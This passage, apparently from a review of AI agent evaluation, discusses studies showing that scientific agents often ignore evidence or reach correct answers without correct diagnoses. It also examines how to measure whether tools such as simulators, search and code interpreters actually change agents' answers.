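The strongest claims against judging agents only by their answers come from research on agents that carry out investigations. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form and test ideas, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution or work out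 a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. Most of the tasks are closer to open investigation than to textbook problems, although many have a known answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded a sample of the trajectories by labelling steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments and linking each step to those it depended on. A trajectory counted as containing ignored evidence if the agent obtained a result that no later step used. On 25 trajectories, the model's coding agreed with that of human experts 95.7% of the time.

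| Pattern | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It ignored some of its evidence | 68% |
| It made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It supported one hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% |

In one run, an agent proposed a molecule whose predicted spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms, while the corresponding signal in the measured spectrum came from three. The agent noted the mismatch but still submitted the molecule.

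These rates combine successful and failed runs, so we cannot tell from them how often agents reached a correct answer despite ignoring evidence. Agents did best on the procedural tasks, yet they also ignored evidence most often there, 82% of the time, compared with 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses. Either ignoring a result does little harm when the procedure is known, or the coding counts routine tool output as evidence that needs a response. The coding also covers only what an agent wrote, and an agent might use a result without mentioning it.

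To test whether a good start would help, Ríos-García and colleagues began new runs with part of an earlier trajectory, including its tool calls and results. In the procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate, and steps from a failed run lowered it only a little. In chemical synthesis planning, ion identification and working out molecules from spectra, early steps from a successful run did not help. Success improved only when the agent received all but the last step or two. By then, much of the investigation was already done, so the improvement is weak evidence that the agent could carry one out.

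They conclude that outcome-based evaluation cannot detect these failures. That is true of a single correct answer, but their repeated runs did reveal unreliable agents without anyone labeling the agents' steps. In ion identification and in inferring molecules from spectra, the chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six runs.

### Repairs without a diagnosis

An agent can also fix a system without knowing what was wrong with it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) measured this with simulated organisms, each with 20 genes connected in a hidden network. In each organism, a gene or an outside signal is stuck in an abnormal state. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, such as blocking a gene and observing three traits. It must then name the fault before proposing a way to return the traits to their healthy range.

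Seven models each attempted 60 organisms, for 420 sessions in all. The table gives the results for 20 organisms of medium difficulty, published in November 2026.

| Agent | Fault identified | Traits restored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
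| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| No treatment | Not applicable | 15% |

A treatment can work without correcting the faulty gene, because changing another gene further along in the network can compensate for the fault. The simple program restored 70% of the traits without using a language model, so success at this part of the task requires little understanding. A treatment that works this way is still a correct answer to the question asked, but it doesn't prove that the agent found the cause.

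Missing evidence does not explain most of the wrong diagnoses. In 43 of the organisms, at least one other fault would at first have looked the same as the true one, but an available experiment could tell them apart. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, yet named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, an agent suspected the gene G008 and tested it in three ways, and all three results counted against it. After 14 more experiments, the agent blamed G008 anyway, and its treatment worked.

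Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of earlier experiments and two possible faults. When the prompt included the readings that each fault would produce, the models chose the correct fault 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out those readings themselves, they chose correctly only 51% to 74% of the time. So the main difficulty was predicting the readings, and finding the decisive experiment in the record was comparatively easy.

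Gogleva and colleagues argue that evaluators need to look inside an agent's reasoning, but their method also supports judging agents by their answers. The diagnosis is a separate answer that a program can check by exact match against a known reference, and the later tests were new questions with known answers. They needed the recorded experiments to choose those questions, but nobody had to grade the quality of individual steps. This approach is much harder in real research, where the cause may be unknown and nobody can simulate every experiment the agent might have run.

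### What repeated runs can reveal

Running a problem several times is a good way to detect lucky answers. An agent guessing among four options has only a 1.6% chance of being right three times in a row. But an agent that has memorised the answer will be right every time, and so will one whose errors always cancel. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more samples can reduce random error but leave a shared systematic error unchanged.

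Different models can share such an error. On one AtmosCoder-Bench problem about gravity, 27 of 48 runs across the 16 configurations returned the same wrong value. Comparing that value with the reference answer revealed the error.

Checking against a reference answer does not catch a mistake that changes the result too little to put it outside the tolerance, such as the omitted polarity correction in MedPhysBench. The designers could ask for the correction as a separate result, with a much tighter tolerance, but only if they anticipated the omission. A person reading the steps could notice it without having expected it.

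## Whether the tools made the difference

Many models could solve the beam problem without a code interpreter, because the three formulas need only a few lines of arithmetic. If an agent calls the interpreter and gets all three results right, its trajectory doesn't show whether it needed the tool. Repeating the run or changing the problem's numbers doesn't settle this, since the agent may make an unnecessary call and be right every time. A better test is to give a model the same problems with and without tools and compare its answers problem by problem.

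### Four outcomes

| | Right without tools | Wrong without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right with tools | Right both ways | Corrected by tools |
| Wrong with tools | Spoiled by tools | Wrong both ways |

Suppose that, out of N problems, B are right both ways, C are corrected and S are spoiled. Then:

score with tools = (B + C)/N

score without tools = (B + S)/N

net gain = (C − S)/N

An agent that corrects 12 answers out of 100 and spoils 9 has a net gain of 3 points, the same as an agent that corrects 3 and spoils none. The first agent has more room to improve because its developer could look for what spoiled the 9 answers.

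Some answers change between runs by chance. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 problems, with or without tools, then on average it will solve 36 in both runs, 24 only with tools, 24 only without tools, and 16 in neither run. The net gain is zero, but someone who looked only at the 24 problems solved only with tools might think the tools were very useful. A second run without tools would show how many answers change by chance.

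The two runs should also have the same prompt and the same limit on reasoning, except where the tools require a difference. In practice, they often differ in ways the tools don't require.

### Two agents that work on images

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, tested two open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, on 15 sets of problems involving photographs, text in images, charts, mathematics and logic. Both agents can write Python code to crop an image or do a calculation, then continue from the result. In one example, an agent was asked what a glove in a picture of street food was made of. It wrote code that only displayed the original picture again, then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first attempt.

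Guo and colleagues compared each agent with the same agent prompted not to use code, and with a separate seven-billion-parameter model trained on material from DeepEyesV2's training data with the tool calls removed. For 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one of these alternatives also solved the problem. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

These percentages understate how useful the tools were, because each problem had two chances to be solved without them. The published breakdown lets us compare each agent only with itself. Without code, DeepEyesV2 still solved about 85% of the problems it had solved with tools, and Thyme about 91%. The percentages also leave out problems that the agents solved only without tools.

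The four outcomes give a fuller picture. For DeepEyesV2, compared with its own runs without code, they were:

| Type of problem | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 59.1% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| Text in images | 69.7% | 20.4% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Charts | 68.1% | 17.6% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| Mathematics and logic | 39.8% | 37.1% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
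| All | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |

The table covers only problems on which the agent called a tool, but DeepEyesV2 called one on about 28,000 problems, nearly the whole set. Almost exactly as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Either the tools helped on some problems and hurt about equally on others, or many of the changes were due to chance.

Thyme called a tool on only 804 problems, about 3% of the set. Its 96.0% therefore mostly compares runs in which it never used a tool, so it is weak evidence of whether the tools helped. On the 123 mathematics and logic problems where Thyme called a tool, it corrected about 27 answers and made about four correct answers wrong. This is the clearest benefit in the study, though Guo and colleagues advise caution because the group is small.

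Thyme's results also show how much a change of prompt can affect a score. When the prompt forbade code, the model's score on MathVerse, one of the mathematics sets, fell from 47.3% to 41.6%, or about 220 fewer correct answers. The model had used tools to correct only about 27 answers across all six mathematics and logic sets. The new prompt must therefore have caused most of the fall by changing how the model worked on problems where it would not have called a tool.

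### Keeping only the call or only its result

Guo and colleagues also edited the agents' trajectories before the final answer. In one test, they kept the agent's code but left its result blank. In the other, they removed the code and kept the result. If an agent relies on what a tool returns, removing the result should hurt its performance more than removing the code.

Removing the code usually lowered DeepEyesV2's scores more than removing the result did. On ChartQA, a set of chart questions, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with the full trajectory, 87.1% with only the code and 80.2% with only the result. On MathVerse, the scores were 52.2%, 48.0% and 40.2%, so the result did contribute something there. Thyme's answers changed slightly less often when the result was kept than when the code was kept.

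Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents learned the pattern of calling tools more reliably than they learned to benefit from them. Another explanation for DeepEyesV2 is that writing code helps even if the code never runs, because the program sets out the calculation step by step and the model can finish it without the interpreter. The agent also never saw a result without code before it in training, which could lower the score for reasons unrelated to the tool's value.

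A third test used an LLM judge to find tool calls that supplied new, correct information that the agent then used. Of the problems with such calls, DeepEyesV2 had also solved 59.7% without code, and Thyme had solved 79.4%. Someone who read only the trajectory could reasonably think the tool had been essential.

The study covers two small open models and general visual and mathematical problems. The agents had no simulators or scientific databases, and a model can solve many of these problems without tools. The findings are a good reason to run the comparison on other benchmarks, but they aren't enough to predict the result.

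### Laboratory questions

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stronger models with and without tools on harder scientific material. Its 1,116 questions cover chemistry, biology and materials science, with images such as spectra, gels and microscope pictures. In the version with results from late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest both without tools (54.9%) and with them (56.1%). Eleven models could choose to use tools. Gemini 4 Argon had only web search, and the other ten also had a code interpreter.

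All eleven models scored higher with tools than without. Qwen3.8 Flash gained the most, rising from 36.6% to 45.5%. Across all the models, 1,150 answers changed from wrong to right and 681 from right to wrong. The net gain of 469 correct answers averages about 3.8 percentage points per model.

Han and colleagues then looked for the cause of each changed answer. A language model proposed one after reading the two responses and the record of tool calls, and experts checked and sometimes revised it. The experts concluded that tools had played a substantial part in 708 of the corrections and 250 of the spoiled answers. That leaves 442 corrections and 431 spoiled answers with other causes. These nearly cancel out, as random changes would, so almost all of the overall gain comes from changes the experts attributed to tools.

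This is not true of every model. Gemini 4 Argon corrected 58 wrong answers and spoiled 45 right ones, but the experts attributed only four of the corrections and one of the spoiled answers to search, so the rise in its score from 54.9% to 56.1% is weak evidence that tools helped it. Tools corrected 42 of GPT-6 Astra's answers and spoiled 20, but other changes corrected only 11 and spoiled 32, so its score rose by one question.

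The table groups the changes that the experts attributed to tools.

| Effect | Cause | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Search found a missing scientific fact | 340 |
| Corrected | Code helped to analyse the image | 263 |
| Corrected | Search confirmed or corrected an interpretation | 74 |
| Corrected | Code did a calculation | 29 |
| Spoiled | The model gave tool results too much weight, or relied on misleading ones | 118 |
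| Spoiled | The model chose an unsuitable method, calculation or search | 62 |
| Spoiled | The model misread a tool's output or made an error in its code | 41 |
| Spoiled | The model used tools excessively, repeated itself or failed to stop | 26 |

Five other cases did not fit these groups. In one, a tool returned the answer itself. This could have been a serious problem because many of the questions come from published papers, but the experts identified only this one case among the 708 corrections. The true number may be somewhat higher, because a "missing scientific fact" can be very close to the answer. In a benchmark based on published work, part of any gain from search reflects skill at finding information rather than interpreting the experiment.

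Nearly half of the spoiled answers gave outside information too much weight compared with the evidence in the question, as an engineer would by using a handbook value for a material when the drawing specifies a different one. Excessive tool use belongs to the smallest group, which makes up about a tenth of the spoiled answers.

The three models that scored best without tools improved little with them in the runs that Han and colleagues examined. With tools, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 14 more questions correctly, Gemini 4 Argon 13 more and GPT-6 Astra one more. GPT-5.5, an older model, answered 85 more. Stronger models may gain less because they already know more of the facts and read images better. But the comparison is rough, because the interfaces sometimes differed between the two runs and the surviving records do not show whether GPT-5.5 used the same reasoning effort in both.

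### Questions that require a simulator

The largest measured gains come from a benchmark without images. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions about the chemistry of water in contact with minerals and gases. The agent has to describe each situation in an input file for PHREEQC, a free geochemistry simulator, run the simulation, find the right number in the report and choose one of four options. It can take at most 24 steps.

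One question is about the pH of pure water after adding a thousandth of a mole of sulphuric acid. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. A chemist could work out on paper that the pH is about 2.7, but would need the simulator, or a very careful calculation with the same data, to choose among the four options.

A follow-up paper, *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), ran all 200 questions through the simulator and found that 42 were defective. Some lacked units, for example, and others had answers that changed with the simulator's numerical settings. The table gives the scores on the other 158 questions. In the runs with the simulator, the agent received either a list of the report's sections, which it could open, or the report itself, shortened if it exceeded 100,000 characters.

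| Model | Best score without the simulator | With a list of sections | With the report itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.2% | 91.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.2% | 75.3% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9% | 57.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 57.0% | 67.7% |

With the list of sections, the simulator raised scores by 15.8 to 45.6 percentage points. On the original 200 questions, it raised them by 15.0 to 41.5 points, so the defective questions do not explain the gains. Asking the models to reason step by step without the simulator was a poor substitute. It changed scores on the 200 questions by at most eight points and lowered them for two of the five models.

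The exception was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 40.5% on the 200 questions without the simulator and 23.5% with the list of sections. With the list, 47 of its 50 readable answers were right, but on 117 questions it reached the 24-step limit without answering, partly because it opened the files so many times. When it received the report itself, its score rose to 47.0%. The harness's step limit can therefore cause a net loss even if the tool gives accurate results.

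### Spoiled answers and lucky guesses

Zhang and colleagues stress that every model also got some problems wrong with the simulator that it had got right without it. With the list of sections, GPT-5.2 corrected 77 answers and made 24 correct ones wrong, while GPT-5.1 corrected 62 and made 32 wrong. They interpret this as the tool causing errors on problems the models could already solve.

A simpler explanation is that many of the earlier answers were guesses. Guessing among four options gets about 50 of 200 questions right, and GPT-5.2 got 55 right when it answered directly. If those 55 were mostly lucky guesses, the agent should fail them about as often as it fails questions overall. The original results fit this explanation quite well.

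| Model | Right without the simulator, of 200 | Share of these wrong with it | Share of all questions wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 35.2% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 43.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 41.0% | 46.0% |

On this benchmark, it is usually inaccurate to say that tools spoiled a correct answer. Only GPT-5.4 lost noticeably more of its earlier correct answers than expected from its overall error rate, about four more. A model's answers can also vary widely between runs. In four runs with the simulator, GPT-5.1 got 118 of the 200 questions right at least once and wrong at least once.

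### Where the simulator runs failed

An expert reviewed GPT-5.4's 55 wrong answers in the original test. In 33 of them, the model had confidently described the wrong situation to the simulator. In 12, the right value was in the output but the model did not use it. The simulation failed in only three. As with COMSOL in FEABench, an input file that runs can still describe the wrong problem. For example, an agent may leave out the instruction to calculate the pH from the balance of charges, so the simulator uses the pH it was given.

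Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the step limit in more than 60% of their failures, often after repeatedly trying to fix the input. GPT-5.1 never reached the limit on the questions it failed, so extra steps would probably not have helped.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse when they had to open the report themselves. Zhang and colleagues first thought these models had trouble navigating it. In the follow-up, they reran the agents' input files, 11,007 simulations in all, to check whether each agent had calculated the right value, seen it and used it. The models had calculated the right value about as often as before, but in 42% to 60% of their runs, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 never opened the simulator's report. They usually read a second file they had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits.

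On the sulphuric acid question, the report gave a pH of 2.751, while GPT-5.1's own file gave 2.75065. The model truncated this to 2.750 and chose the wrong option. An instruction to round correctly did not help. When the prompt told the agents to take their answer from the report, those that had seen the correct value were right about 99% of the time, and GPT-5.4's score rose from about 73% to 81.6%.

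In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of reading the result separately from the effect of running the simulation. They stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on 131 questions, then let it continue with either the report or the list of sections. It scored 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the list, although the simulation was the same. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two complete runs, in which the agent might have written different input files.

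These mistakes affect the scores more than they would affect an engineer's work. The difference between a pH of 2.750 and 2.751 is too small to affect a typical design, and a tolerance of even 0.1% would accept both. But the mistakes do show that the measured benefit of a tool depends on how the harness presents the tool's results. The choice of harness also had large effects. On 50 of the questions, GPT-5.4 scored 72% in the researchers' harness and 86% in OpenAI's Codex, though Codex also used a higher reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% in the researchers' harness and 60% in Claude Code.

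### When a tool can be expected to matter

The evidence that tools can help is strong. The simulator roughly doubled the scores of the three best models on the geochemistry questions, and access to tools raised the average success rate on SciAgentBench from 23.3% to 28.3%. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the problems. The answer options in the geochemistry questions are too close together for estimation to work, so any agent that can operate the simulator is almost guaranteed a large gain. Such a benchmark is a good test of whether an agent can use the tool, but it doesn't measure how often engineers' problems require one.

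A simulator should matter most when the answer depends on many linked equations or small time steps, such as modeling water that flows through rock and reacts with it, or finding the stresses in a part with a complicated shape. Even a model that gets all the physics right may be unable to carry out these calculations in its written reasoning.

Look-up tools matter when the problem leaves out a fact that the model doesn't know. In WirelessBench, for example, models without the signal tool had to guess the signal quality. On the laboratory questions, search supplied the largest group of corrections. The model may already remember a common material property, in which case looking it up only confirms the value and doesn't change the answer.

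Code that crops, enlarges or measures an image can help when the necessary detail is hard to see, and it accounted for more than a third of the corrections that Han and colleagues attributed to tools. It helps little when the model can already read the image. In the beam problem, enlarging the drawing might prevent the agent from misreading the length, but running the formulas in Python would not.

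A calculator is least likely to matter for short textbook problems with familiar formulas. On the laboratory questions, calculation accounted for only 29 of the 706 corrections in the table. Which problems require tools also changes as models improve. In ToolGate, GPT-5.5 needed no software for many finite-element questions that two other models had failed without it. A comparison with and without tools therefore applies only to one model in one harness, and researchers have to repeat it for each new model.
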